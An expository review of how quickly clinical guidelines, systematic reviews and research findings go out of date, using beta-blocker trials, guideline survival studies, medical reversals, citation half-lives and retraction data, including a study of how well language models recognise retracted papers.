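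REDUCE-AMI followed 5,020 patients with preserved heart function after a heart attack. Of those on beta-blockers, 7.9% died or had another heart attack, compared with 8.3% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction with preserved or mildly reduced ejection fraction*). The American College of Cardiology and its partners published their new guideline on 27 February 2025 (ACC, 2025). It still gave its strongest grade to starting a beta-blocker within 24 hours for patients who can safely take one. *2025 ACC AHA Guideline for Management of ACS* (Rao and colleagues, 2025), the full text, acknowledges the trial, calls the best length of treatment "unclear" in patients with preserved function, and notes that more studies are under way. A careful reader could take that as a warning that the advice might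 soon change.

Two more results came out at the European cardiology congress in August 2025, and they disagreed. In REBOOT, with 8,438 patients, beta-blockers made no difference. In the combined Norwegian and Danish trials, BETAMI–DANBLOCK, 14.2% of patients on the drugs had one of the events being counted, compared with 16.3% of those not on them. The results may differ partly because the researchers counted different events. The review *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes* lists three kinds for REBOOT and six for BETAMI–DANBLOCK. Both studies also included patients with mildly reduced heart function, who seem to respond differently.

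Researchers then pooled the trials' data and separated patients by heart function. Among 17,801 patients with preserved function, 8.1% of those on beta-blockers died, had a heart attack or developed heart failure, compared with 8.3% of the rest. Among 1,885 patients with mildly reduced function, the drugs cut the rate of these events by about a quarter. The new evidence undermines routine long-term treatment for patients with preserved function but supports it for those with mildly reduced function.

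Jernberg (2026), who had worked on REDUCE-AMI and the pooled analysis, argued in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* in February 2026 that the guidelines should now change for patients with preserved function and no other reason to take the drugs. In April 2026 Zhao and colleagues still treated the 2025 document as the current US guideline. By then the issuer lag was five months if the decisive evidence was the pooled analysis of November 2025, and about two years if it was REDUCE-AMI. Issuer lag is measured from when the evidence became decisive, and cardiologists can reasonably disagree about when that was. At the following European congress, on 31 August 2026, a speaker was still arguing one side of the question in the talk *No more beta-blockers for post-myocardial infarction patients* (ESC, 2026).

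Whether the US guideline is outdated also depends on what the doctor asks. Zhao and colleagues separate three decisions: starting the drug in hospital, continuing it for the long term, and stopping it in a patient who already takes it. On stopping, *Beta-blocker interruption not noninferior to continuation following myocardial infarction* (Yang and Liblik, 2024) reports a trial that failed to show that stopping was no worse than continuing. *SMART-DECISION* (ACC, 2026) reports a Korean trial of 2,540 patients that did show this. Of those who stopped after at least a year, 7.2% died, had another heart attack or went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 9.0% of those who continued. The table compares the guidelines with the trials. Its UK entry follows the summary of NICE's 2020 guideline in Primary Care Notebook, a reference site for clinicians.

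| Decision, with preserved function | Guidelines | Recent trials |
|---|---|---|
| Start within 24 hours | US 2025: yes, strongest grade | No direct test in REBOOT, which assigned treatment at discharge or up to 14 days later |
| Continue for years | Europe 2023: consider it. US 2025: best duration unclear | No benefit in the pooled analysis |
| Stop after a year | US 2023: may be reasonable to reassess the need. UK 2020: do not offer the drug more than a year after the attack without another reason | One trial found stopping no worse, and an earlier one could not show this |

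The 2020 UK guideline agrees more closely with the 2025 trials on long-term treatment than the 2023 European guideline does, but a system that ranked guidelines by date would put the European one first. Neither replaces the other because they have different issuers, so doctors in London and Madrid can each consult a current guideline and get different advice.

A newer page can also be wrong. The British Cardiovascular Society's *B-blockers in patients post MI with preserved EF* summarises the pooled analysis and gives 335 and 326 as the numbers of patients who died, had a heart attack or developed heart failure. Those figures count only the deaths. Zhao and colleagues give the correct totals, 717 and 748. The summary's percentages are right, so a reader could catch the error by dividing 335 by the 8,831 patients in the group, which gives 3.8% instead of 8.1%. But because the summary is newer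 than the analysis, a system that preferred the newer source would repeat the wrong counts, and a grounding check would pass them.

### True or only in force?

"Start a beta-blocker within 24 hours" is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false. Whether it is in force depends on what the issuer has decided, and NICE accordingly presents its recommendations as its own view. But the US recommendation also gives a reason, that early treatment reduces the risk of another heart attack and of dangerous heart rhythms. That reason is a factual claim, and its truth does not depend on what the issuer decides.

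An AI system's answer can contain both kinds of statement. "The 2025 US guideline recommends a beta-blocker" is true if the recommendation is in force. "Beta-blockers prevent deaths in patients like this one" is true only if they do, whatever the guideline recommends. "This patient should take a beta-blocker" relies on both, and doctors most want help with statements of this kind.

It makes sense to build a safety check around the advice in force, because anyone can confirm from the issuer's records what that is, and a named body is responsible for it. Following the evidence directly is riskier. In August 2025, a system that updated its advice from the latest trial could have reached opposite conclusions depending on whether it found REBOOT or BETAMI–DANBLOCK first. Guideline committees exist partly to prevent this by weighing the trials together.

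However, advice can be in force and still harm people. For those ten months, a check of this kind would have approved the EAU's advice on sacituzumab govitecan, despite the failed trial and the severe side effects. So it is better to treat being in force as a minimum requirement. A check should reject an answer that presents a replaced recommendation as current, and warn the doctor when a regulator's notice, a failed confirmatory trial or a large pooled analysis conflicts with advice that still stands. The warning should not overrule the guideline by itself, because deciding whether the new evidence is strong enough to do so takes clinical judgement. Claims about a drug's effects should be checked against the trials, even when a current guideline repeats them.

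For a patient with preserved function, an answer that met this standard could give the 2025 US recommendation to start treatment within 24 hours, note that the guideline does not specify how long treatment should last, and report that the pooled trials of November 2025 found no benefit from continuing for years. Each statement has a date and a source, so a later reader can check whether it is still true.

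## How fast clinical guidance goes out of date

The EAU dropped sacituzumab govitecan within a year of its 2024 edition, while doctors have prescribed beta-blockers after heart attacks for nearly half a century. To estimate how much of its corpus still holds, a hospital needs an average over many pieces of advice, not just two examples. In estimates published since 2001, the median time before advice goes out of date ranges from two years to almost six. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted, so each figure should be reported with its definition.

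### Whole guidelines

In 2000, 17 guidelines from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) were still in circulation. Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, assessed whether they were still valid. They surveyed the 170 members of the panels that had drafted the guidelines, 71% of whom replied, and searched the literature up to March 2000 for evidence that would change the advice. Seven guidelines needed a major update and six needed a minor one. Three were still valid, and the team could not reach a conclusion about the last.

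The survival curve they estimated from these judgements fell to 90% at 3.6 years (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 4.6 years) and to 50% at 5.8 years (5.0 to 6.6 years). The intervals show how far chance might have moved the estimates.

AHRQ's own report on the same guidelines, *Current Validity of AHRQ Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2002), recommends withdrawing the seven most outdated. They covered depression, cataract, sickle cell disease, enlarged prostate, unstable angina, heart failure and fluid in the middle ear. Of the three guidelines judged still valid, two dealt with pressure ulcers and one with rehabilitation after heart disease. A guideline belonged in the "withdraw" group if new evidence cast doubt on a key recommendation or called for one that the guideline lacked. In the second case, every sentence in the old guideline might still be true, but an AI system that quoted it accurately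 could leave out the best treatment.

Alderson, Alderson and Tan (2014), in *Median life span of a cohort*, got a similar result from a survival analysis of NICE guidelines. About 86% were up to date three years after publication, and the median lifespan was 60 months (confidence interval 51 to 69). Both studies found a lifespan of five to six years, though they examined guidelines from issuers in different countries, more than a decade apart.

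Both curves also get steeper as the guidelines age. Among the NICE guidelines, 14% went out of date in the first three years, and 42% of the rest did so in the next two. At the time, NICE assessed its guidelines three years after publication, so the timing of those assessments may explain part of the drop. The AHRQ curve bends similarly, but 17 guidelines are too few to say much about its shape.

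Shekelle and colleagues advised reassessing every guideline after three years. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, they based this on the lower end of the confidence interval, 2.6 years, for when one guideline in ten is out of date. A review at three years could therefore come slightly after that point.

Other researchers have since used the five-year median as a rule of thumb. *Pre-Participation Evaluation of Recreational and Competitive Athletes*, a review of guidelines on health checks for athletes, searched only for guidelines published in 2012 or later, on the grounds that about half of guidelines expire within five years and any older than ten "was presumably outdated". The second claim doesn't follow from the first. If half of the remaining guidelines expired every five years, a quarter would still be valid after ten.

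### Systematic reviews

The systematic reviews behind guidelines have a similar median time to going out of date, but some become outdated sooner. Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005, each of which pooled randomised trials of a drug, device or procedure. They looked for signals that a review needed updating. A numerical signal occurred when adding new trials made a result gain or lose statistical significance, or changed the size of an effect by at least half. Numerical changes counted only if they concerned deaths or one of the review's main outcomes. Other signals were qualitative, such as a newly discovered harm or a caveat that would affect a doctor's decision.

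Of the 100 reviews, 57 had a signal, and the median time before one appeared was 5.5 years (confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6). But 7% had a signal before they were published, 15% had one within a year of publication, and 23% within two years.

The figures are best read as the time until a review should be checked again, because a signal that a review may be out of date does not prove its findings wrong. A very small change can make a result gain or lose statistical significance, and the team judged the reviews without specialists in each subject.

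### Single recommendations

A doctor's question usually concerns one recommendation, so the lifespan of a whole guideline only roughly indicates whether the answer still holds. Spanish researchers therefore studied individual recommendations. They sampled 113 of the 249 recommendations in four guidelines from the Spanish national programme, published in 2008 and 2009, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke prevention and childhood obesity.

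The team repeated the original literature searches to cover roughly the next four years and found 39,136 references, of which 668 were relevant to the sampled recommendations. From these, clinical experts and a specialist in guideline methods picked 69 "key references", studies strong enough that they might trigger an update. The team counted a recommendation as expired from the day its first key reference was published. By this standard, 25 of the 113 recommendations had expired.

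One year after the original search, 92.0% of the recommendations were still valid, falling to 85.7% after two years, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four. The researchers had planned to report the median lifespan but couldn't, because the share still valid never fell to half. The yearly loss slowed slightly, from 8% in the first year to about 4% of the remaining recommendations in the fourth, but only 25 recommendations went out of date, so the slowdown could be due to chance.

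The work took 43 people about 1,170 hours, or roughly ten hours for each recommendation in the sample. That may help explain why so few studies of this kind exist.

### What issuers keep, change and drop

Comparing two editions of a guideline to see what the issuer changed takes less work. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) did this for 11 guidelines from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, first published between 1998 and 2007 and revised between 2006 and 2013. They looked only at class I recommendations, the strongest kind, which tell doctors to give a treatment or perform a procedure.

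Of 619 such recommendations, the next edition kept 495 (80.0%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9.2%) and omitted 67 (10.8%). Medical Xpress (2014) reports that 8.9% were downgraded (about 55 recommendations) and 0.3% were reversed (about two). The share kept varied from 15.4% in one guideline to 94.1% in another. These figures compare one edition with the next, and the time between editions varied, so they can't be converted directly into a yearly rate.

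When an updated guideline omits earlier advice, it is hard to tell whether the committee rejected the advice, moved it elsewhere or decided that it no longer needed stating. *Updated recommendations* (Martínez García, McFarlane and colleagues, 2014) compared nine partly updated NICE guidelines with their originals, which were a median of 7.2 years older. NICE had deleted 124 of the 1,106 original recommendations. It explained few of the deletions, and the most common reason it gave was that the recommendation fell outside the guideline's scope.

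NICE had replaced another 78 recommendations after reviewing the evidence. It gave a reason for 33 of these replacements, citing new evidence for 21 and a change in writing style for 11. So a recommendation marked as new may contain the old advice in different words.

When NICE updated the guidance in that study, it did not formally review the evidence for 783 of the original recommendations (70.8%). These remained in force, but that is poor evidence that they were right. Of the 229 that NICE deleted, replaced or reviewed and kept, only 27 were unchanged. A review would probably change a smaller share of the other 783, because NICE presumably chose to review the parts where it expected change.

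The most closely monitored recommendations come from NICE's COVID-19 living guidelines, in which NICE updated single recommendations as evidence arrived. Its staff searched for new studies every week and checked on trials in progress every month. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 recommendations from 26 guidelines between March 2020 and August 2022, counting each revised version as a new recommendation. The median lifespan was 739 days, and a quarter lasted 332 days or less.

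Two years is shorter than the five or six in the earlier studies, partly because this was a new disease with many trials and partly because of how a lifespan was defined. Any update or withdrawal ended a lifespan, including 163 minor updates that made changes such as repairing a link or clarifying a sentence, without a new review of the evidence. A major update counted even when the new review left the advice unchanged.

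The 739 days may also partly reflect administrative withdrawals. More than half of the recommendations (620) concerned how services were organised during the pandemic, and McFarlane and colleagues note that NICE commonly withdrew these. For non-drug treatments, the median and the 75th percentile are both 775 days, which suggests that NICE ended many recommendations at once. New evidence arriving study by study would be unlikely to cause that.

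### Why the figures differ

The measured rate at which guidance goes out of date depends most on whether one counts whole guidelines or single recommendations. If each recommendation has a 77.8% chance of lasting four years, as in the Spanish sample, and recommendations expire independently, the chance that all ten in a ten-recommendation guideline are still valid after four years is 0.778^10, or about 8%. The true chance is higher because one trial can affect several recommendations, so those in the same guideline tend to expire together. But a guideline will still usually contain some outdated advice long before most of its advice is outdated.

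Whether the guideline as a whole then counts as outdated is a matter of choice. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* considers how many of the 37 recommendations in a heart failure guideline must be invalid before the whole needs updating. A majority would clearly be enough. At the Spanish rate, about eight of the 37 would have expired after four years. That is well short of a majority, but the eight could quite possibly include the one a doctor needs. Under AHRQ's rule, a single doubtful recommendation was enough if it was a key one.

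Lifespan estimates also depend on which event marks the end. The Spanish researchers counted guidance as out of date when the new evidence came out, while McFarlane and colleagues waited until the issuer published a change. The two dates differ by the issuer lag, which was about ten months for sacituzumab govitecan.

German cancer guidelines give a rough idea of how long that lag can be. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* traced 22 new treatments that entered those guidelines between 2022 and 2024. Recommendations based on phase III trials, the large comparisons that usually settle whether a treatment works, appeared on average 1.7 years after the trial was published. Those based only on earlier-phase trials took an average of three years. These averages leave out treatments the guidelines had not yet adopted, and they concern new advice, so the lag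 for removing old advice could be different. Still, a study that counts official changes will probably date many expiries a year or more late.

Guidance can go out of date for reasons that a search for new trials does not find. According to *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, these include changes in how people value different outcomes, in the cost of treatment and in a health system's resources. The AHRQ, Spanish and systematic review studies looked for new evidence, so they would have counted advice as valid if its only problem was that it had become unaffordable.

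The share of documents found to be out of date also depends on whether age is counted from publication or from the end of the literature search. Shojania and colleagues found that 23% of their reviews had a signal within two years of publication, but only 11% did within two years of the end of the search. For guidelines, *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines* found a median of 25 months between literature search and publication, with a range of 6 to 56 months. If German recommendations age like the Spanish ones, about one in seven is already out of date when a typical guideline is published.

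A few publications avoid these difficulties by defining "outdated" by age alone. Vélez, Velásquez-Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a strategy for identifying recommendations prioritized for implementation*, report that 425 of 958 recommendations used in Colombia (44.4%) were outdated. They assessed the documents in April 2020 and counted any published at least five years earlier as outdated. They wanted to find advice that the health system had yet to put into practice, and an age limit is a reasonable shortcut for that. But the 44.4% reflects only the documents' age, so it isn't comparable to the Spanish 22%.

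### Disagreement over what counts as outdated

Even with a written definition, experts may disagree about what meets it. In the Spanish study, two clinical experts and a methods specialist assessed each reference. On which references were key, agreement between the clinicians and the methods specialist had a kappa between 0.1 and 0.2, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences in online meetings, so the published curve depends on what they agreed there. Another panel could have drawn a noticeably different curve from the same literature, and the confidence intervals don't account for that uncertainty.

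Whether guidelines count as mostly outdated or mostly sound also depends on how much new evidence is enough to justify an update. Before the search, the Spanish team asked clinical experts about all 249 recommendations. The 17 experts who replied knew of relevant new studies for 140 of them but thought an update was justified for only 68. Likewise, 13 of the 17 AHRQ guidelines needed at least a minor update, but only seven needed a major one.

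Outdated advice is rarely the opposite of current advice, which makes this sort of disagreement easier to miss. Only one of the 113 Spanish recommendations, on drug treatment for depression, changed direction. Two-thirds of the key references changed the quality of the evidence behind a recommendation, which can strengthen or weaken the support for the advice. In the cardiology guidelines, about two in 619 strong recommendations were reversed.

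Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, looked for reversals over a much longer period. Of the guidelines that 20 societies published on digestive and liver disease between 1990 and 2019, 129 had at least two versions. They found 11 reversals, in which the newer version advised against something the older one had recommended and put no other test or treatment in its place.

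One of these concerned pentoxifylline, a drug for severe alcoholic hepatitis, which is liver inflammation caused by drinking. In 2010 the American College of Gastroenterology suggested considering it, based on one trial that showed fewer deaths. By 2018 the college cited nine trials in which the drug did not improve short-term survival, along with two pooled analyses, and wrote that the evidence did not support it.

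A different definition of reversal could raise or lower the count of 11. The count includes some changes that look more like softening, such as when a liver society that had listed morbid obesity as a reason to refuse a transplant later called it only a relative reason. But the definition excludes every case in which a better treatment replaced the old one, and it requires the new edition to advise against the old practice. If a new edition simply dropped a drug from a list, Neuman and colleagues would class the change as an omission, and they found 67 omissions. So even when few recommendations are reversed, there may be a good deal of advice that doctors should no longer follow.

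An outdated recommendation from an AI system is more likely to be too confident, incomplete or poorly supported than to be the opposite of current advice. These errors are usually less dangerous, but they will be harder for a doctor to spot.

### What predicts early obsolescence

Heavy research activity is the most plausible warning sign that guidance will go out of date. In the Spanish sample, 18 of the 25 expired recommendations had more new linked studies than the median recommendation. This evidence is somewhat weak, because the survival curves for recommendations with many and few linked studies did not differ reliably. The contrast was clearer in the COVID-19 guidelines, where advice on drugs had a median lifespan of 335 days, compared with 775 days for other treatments. New drug trials were reporting results constantly.

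Systematic reviews of cardiovascular topics went out of date fastest. At any given age, a cardiovascular review that had no signal yet was 2.7 times as likely as other reviews to receive one (confidence interval 1.36 to 5.34). Reviews whose original trials disagreed had about twice the usual risk. In a longer analysis of the same reviews, those that pooled more than 13 studies lasted longer. But no feature significantly predicted a signal within a review's first two years, when an early warning would be most useful.

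The evidence on subject matter is otherwise mixed. Topic made no detectable difference in the Spanish study, but the study covered only four guidelines, so it could have detected only a large difference. In the NICE comparison, replaced and unchanged recommendations differed in topic and purpose. Nearly half of the replaced ones came from a single guideline on fertility, so that result may mostly describe fertility medicine.

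Researchers disagree most about the strength of the underlying evidence. Neuman and colleagues found that recommendations with stronger evidence lasted longer. Where the level of evidence was available, the next edition kept 90.5% of the recommendations supported by multiple randomised trials, 81.0% of those supported by one trial or by observational data, and 73.7% of those supported by opinion. After adjustment for differences between guidelines, the odds of being dropped or weakened were about three times as high for recommendations based on opinion as for those supported by multiple randomised trials. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of research for doctors, reports that the societies still downgraded or reversed 3.8% of the recommendations supported by multiple randomised trials.

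The COVID-19 guidelines show the opposite pattern. Recommendations based on the committee's consensus had a median lifespan of 739 days, compared with 321 for those based on quantitative evidence. Part of the gap arises because many of the consensus recommendations were about running services. Among treatment recommendations alone, those based on consensus still lasted longer, at 354 days compared with 205. In the Spanish sample, good practice points, which are based on the panel's experience, made up 45% of all recommendations and 36% of the expired ones, a difference too small to support a firm conclusion.

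One explanation, which none of the studies tested, would reconcile these results. Advice based on opinion is more likely to be wrong, but it goes out of date only when someone tests it. Cardiologists run many trials, so weak advice in their field has a fair chance of being shown wrong before the next edition. Early in the pandemic, researchers focused on drugs, and each new trial could change advice that already rested on trials. Nobody was running comparable trials on how to arrange a clinic. If this explanation is right, the fact that advice has lasted a long time is reassuring mainly when researchers have kept testing it.

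Much current advice belongs to the less certain group. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines* counted the recommendations in 76 guidelines from 2013 to 2024 and found that only 14.1% had the highest level of evidence, while 46.0% were based on expert opinion. It included recommendations of every strength, whereas Neuman and colleagues studied only the strongest, so their percentages can't be applied directly to all of these recommendations.

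A recommendation's age is a weaker guide to its validity than it seems. Martínez García and colleagues found the same median gap between editions, 8.8 years, for the recommendations NICE replaced and for those it reviewed and kept. The strength of the recommendation made no significant difference either. But the comparison included only 105 recommendations, most of them from guidelines of similar age, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The survival curves clearly show that the share of valid recommendations falls with time, but they help much less in deciding which of several recommendations of similar age have expired.

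### The studies side by side

The percentages and medians in the table are comparable only where the definitions match.

| Study | Sample | What counted as outdated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekelle and colleagues | 17 US guidelines | New evidence and expert judgement called for an update | 90% valid at 3.6 years, half at 5.8 years |
| Shojania and colleagues | 100 systematic reviews | A signal that the review needed updating | Median 5.5 years. 23% had a signal within 2 years of publication, 7% by publication |
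| Alderson and colleagues | NICE guidelines | The guideline was no longer up to date | 86% valid 3 years after publication, median 60 months |
| Spanish cohort | 113 recommendations from 4 guidelines | A new study that might trigger an update | 92.0%, 85.7%, 81.3% and 77.8% valid 1, 2, 3 and 4 years after the search |
| Neuman and colleagues | 619 strong US cardiology recommendations | The next edition downgraded, reversed or omitted it | 495 kept, 57 downgraded or reversed, 67 omitted |
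| Martínez García and colleagues | 1,106 recommendations from 9 NICE guidelines | NICE replaced or deleted it | 7.1% replaced and 11.2% deleted after a median of 7.2 years, 70.8% not reviewed |
| McFarlane and colleagues | 1,182 COVID-19 recommendations from 26 NICE guidelines | Any update or withdrawal, including minor edits | Median 739 days from publication, 335 days for drug treatments |

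## How fast scientific findings are overturned or withdrawn

Clinical guidance rests on the findings of individual studies, and many AI research assistants answer from those studies directly. Unlike guidance, a finding has no issuer to update it, so it is harder to tell when it no longer holds. Researchers have had to ask experts which old conclusions they still believe, or count the trials that contradicted established practice. Retracted findings are easier to identify because retractions come with a public notice.

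### Conclusions about liver disease

Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, measured how long conclusions about cirrhosis and hepatitis stayed true. They took 474 articles from 1945 to 1999, mostly from *The Lancet* and *Gastroenterology*, and copied from each abstract the one conclusion that best summarised the findings. In 2000, six liver specialists judged the conclusions without seeing the date, journal, authors or method. They considered 285 (60%) still true, 91 (19%) obsolete but not false, and 98 (21%) false.

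An AI system that repeats an obsolete conclusion may give a doctor correct information about a test that hospitals no longer use, while one that repeats a false conclusion gives a wrong answer. The survival analysis counted both kinds of conclusion as failures. By that measure, half of the conclusions were still true after 45 years.

Guidelines reach that point in five or six years, partly because one doubtful recommendation can make a whole guideline count as outdated, whereas each item in the liver study was a single conclusion.

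The 45-year figure is also less reliable than it looks. In 2002 the team treated every failed conclusion as having failed in 2000, so a conclusion from 1950 that other researchers disproved in 1960 counted as lasting 50 years. After criticism of this method, Poynard, Thabut and colleagues estimated the year each conclusion had failed in *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (2010). They again arrived at 45 years, with 85% of conclusions surviving for 20 years and 52% for 40. But the same paper reports that at least 87% of conclusions from each type of study survived for 25 years, which is hard to reconcile with 85% at 20 years.

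Meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, did surprisingly badly in the 2002 figures. Only 57% of their conclusions lasted 20 years, compared with 85% for randomised trials and 87% for non-randomised studies. The three types of study no longer differed reliably in the 2010 figures, so it would be unwise to make a search tool give meta-analyses less weight because of the earlier result.

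The difference between positive and negative conclusions held up better in the update, where 72% of negative conclusions survived for 50 years, compared with 40% of positive ones. One negative conclusion was that the hepatitis B virus does not cause primary biliary cirrhosis, a disease of the bile ducts. Poynard and colleagues think the most plausible explanation for the gap is that many published positive findings were false from the start. They reject obsolescence as the reason, but it probably explains part of the gap, because the panel rated 25% of positive conclusions obsolete and only 2% of negative ones. The finding that a drug works can become obsolete when a better drug replaces it, while the finding that a drug does not work stays as useful as it was.

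### Practices that trials contradict

A medical reversal occurs when a study finds that a practice already in use is no better than an older or less intensive one. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40.2%) reversed it, 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed it and the rest were inconclusive.

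In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) extended the search to *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and to the *New England Journal* from 2011 to 2017. They counted only randomised trials and dropped 19 apparent reversals because a systematic review had refuted them. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

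| | Prasad and colleagues | Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Cancer journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of a medical practice | 1,344 | 3,017 | 1,542 |
| Studies of an established practice | 363 (27%) | 1,644 (54%) | 495 (32%) |
| Reversals | 146 | 396 | 64 |
| Reversals as a share of all these studies | 11% | 13% | 4% |
| Reversals as a share of tests of established practice | 40% | 24% | 13% |

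Reversals made up a similar share of all the studies in the two general surveys. The 40% and 24% differ mainly because about a quarter of practices counted as established in one survey and more than half did in the other. Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that their definition was broad, because a practice did not have to be widespread to qualify.

None of these percentages measures the share of medical practice that is wrong, because researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and editors may prefer a trial that contradicts accepted views. The surveys also don't provide a yearly rate, since a practice counts once whether it had lasted five years or fifty.

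Some reversals rest on strong evidence. National stroke guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. But in a trial of about 2,500 stroke patients, 10% of those who wore thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those who did not had a clot, and the stockings caused more adverse events.

Other reversals rest on weaker evidence. The reversal for zopiclone, a sleeping pill, in older people with chronic insomnia comes from a trial with 46 participants, only 12 of them on placebo. A trial that small could easily miss a real benefit. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 109. The team found no review for the other 78.

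### The half-life of facts

In his 2012 book *The Half-Life of Facts*, the network scientist Samuel Arbesman popularised the idea that knowledge decays at a measurable rate. The extracts in Farnam Street's *The Half-life of Facts* compare facts to uranium. Nobody can predict when a single atom will decay, but half the atoms in a large lump will decay in 704 million years. Arbesman argues that large groups of facts are just as predictable, and gives the 45 years from the liver study as an example.

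Radioactive decay has a constant rate, which means that an atom's chance of decaying in the next year does not depend on its age. If facts behaved this way, the share still true after t years would be

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life. With a half-life of 45 years, about 1.5% of the remaining facts would fail each year. The liver study provides a test:

| Age of conclusion | Constant rate | Liver study |
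|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 73% | 85% |
| 40 years | 54% | 52% |
| 50 years | 46% | 26% |

The measured curve falls slowly at first and then faster. The 50-year figure is the least reliable because it comes from the 2002 analysis, which dated failures too late and so moved losses towards the end of the curve. Clough reports that analysis in *Keeping up with medical 'truth'*. The 20-year figure comes from the corrected analysis and still doesn't fit a constant rate well.

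If conclusions failed at a constant rate, about 37 of the 285 that were true in 2000 should have failed by 2009. In the update, only three had. That gap is large, though three is probably an undercount, because the specialists were revising earlier verdicts instead of judging the conclusions afresh, and a change needed the support of three out of five.

A single half-life also assumes that all facts fail at the same rate. Suppose half of a collection has a half-life of five years and the other half has one of 50 years. Half of the whole collection will have failed after about 13 years. After 26 years, 36% would remain, almost all of it from the longer-lived half, compared with 25% if the collection had failed at a constant rate. An old finding that hasn't been overturned may therefore be less likely to be overturned in the future than a new one.

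There are good reasons to expect such mixtures. Farnam Street quotes Arbesman as saying that mathematics changes slowly because a proof is final unless someone finds an error in it. He also says that findings in the social sciences fail faster than those in physics because measurements of people are noisier. How long findings last can also vary within one specialty. In the liver study, 18% of conclusions about diagnosis survived for 50 years, compared with 50% of those about treatment, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors.

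Unlike uranium atoms, which decay independently, facts are often overturned together. In an interview with the free-speech organisation FIRE (*So to Speak podcast transcript*), Arbesman recalls that textbooks gave the number of human chromosomes as 48 for decades, until a recount in the 1950s found 46. The recount showed every textbook with the old number to be wrong at once. A librarian could not have predicted this from an average rate. Arbesman adds that these regularities "are not laws of nature" and that many of the measurements rely on citations.

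### Citations measure use

Citation half-life measures how long publications stay in use. For a journal, it is the median age of its articles cited in a given year. Davis and Cochran (2015), in *Cited Half-Life of the Journal Literature*, examined 13,455 journals and found a mean of 6.5 years, rising by 0.13 years annually. The rise means that researchers are citing older work, but not that findings stay true for longer.

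In *Citation Characteristics and Intellectual Acceptance of Scholarly Monographs* (2008), Tang measured how long after publication scholarly books were cited, using 125 books from each of six fields. The citation half-lives were 13.07 years for physics, 9.38 for economics, 9.17 for mathematics and 7.13 for history. The differences between fields could be due to chance.

The same numbers appear in coverage of Arbesman's book, sometimes with a different meaning. In *The half-life of an economics book*, Cowen (2012) correctly describes the 9.38 years as a measure of citations. A review in the South China Morning Post gives 13.07 years as the time after which physics textbooks "become outdated". In *There Are No Eternal Facts*, an article from Brandeis University, Gardner puts the half-life of the information in a physics textbook at about 13 years. Tang studied scholarly monographs and did not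 test whether their contents were still true.

A theorem remains true after people stop citing the book that contains it, so a citation half-life of nine years for mathematics is compatible with Arbesman's view that it is one of the slowest fields to change. A library that used citation half-lives as expiry dates would discard much sound work. It would also keep some discredited work, because researchers still cite retracted papers.

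### Retraction

Journals usually retract papers for serious error or misconduct, and seldom merely because later studies disagree, so a list of retractions will miss most of the obsolete conclusions and reversed practices described above. Retraction also takes time, because someone has to raise a concern and the journal has to investigate it. Until the notice appears, the paper's official status doesn't show readers or programs that anything is wrong.

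*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took a random sample of 400 from 52,975 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier, and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Of these, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median number of such citations was one, and a single paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210 citations. Some of the citing works may have been discussing the retraction. The researchers tried to find out how the citing works used the papers, but their method failed its accuracy test, mainly because publishers' websites blocked the program reading them.

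OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 papers as retracted, so a program that looks up a paper's status there will nearly always find a retraction that is at least two years old. A model trained on the papers themselves is less likely to have this information. The same researchers searched peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train language models, for 38,422 retracted papers and estimated that it contained about a third of them. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

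### What models remember about retractions

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether models can identify retracted articles without looking them up. Thelwall gave three models running offline the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each article had been retracted. The articles had attracted a lot of attention on social media, and journals had retracted them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' knowledge cutoffs.

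| Model | Recognised as retracted | Wrongly called not retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) | 88% |

All three models missed the same 125 articles. Thelwall chose well-known cases to give the models the best chance, so they would probably do worse on obscure papers. When a model recognised a retraction, the reasons it gave were usually at least partly wrong. Many of the wrong answers cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in the title and abstract, which suggests that the models were searching the text they were given instead of using what they had learned in training.

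On full-text articles from eight journals, only about 0.1% of the models' usable answers wrongly reported a retraction, though some of these included a detailed, invented notice. Three articles in this set turned out to be retracted, with "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title, and the models identified them in eight out of nine attempts. This is a small sample, but the contrast with the main test suggests that models can use a retraction notice when it appears in the text.

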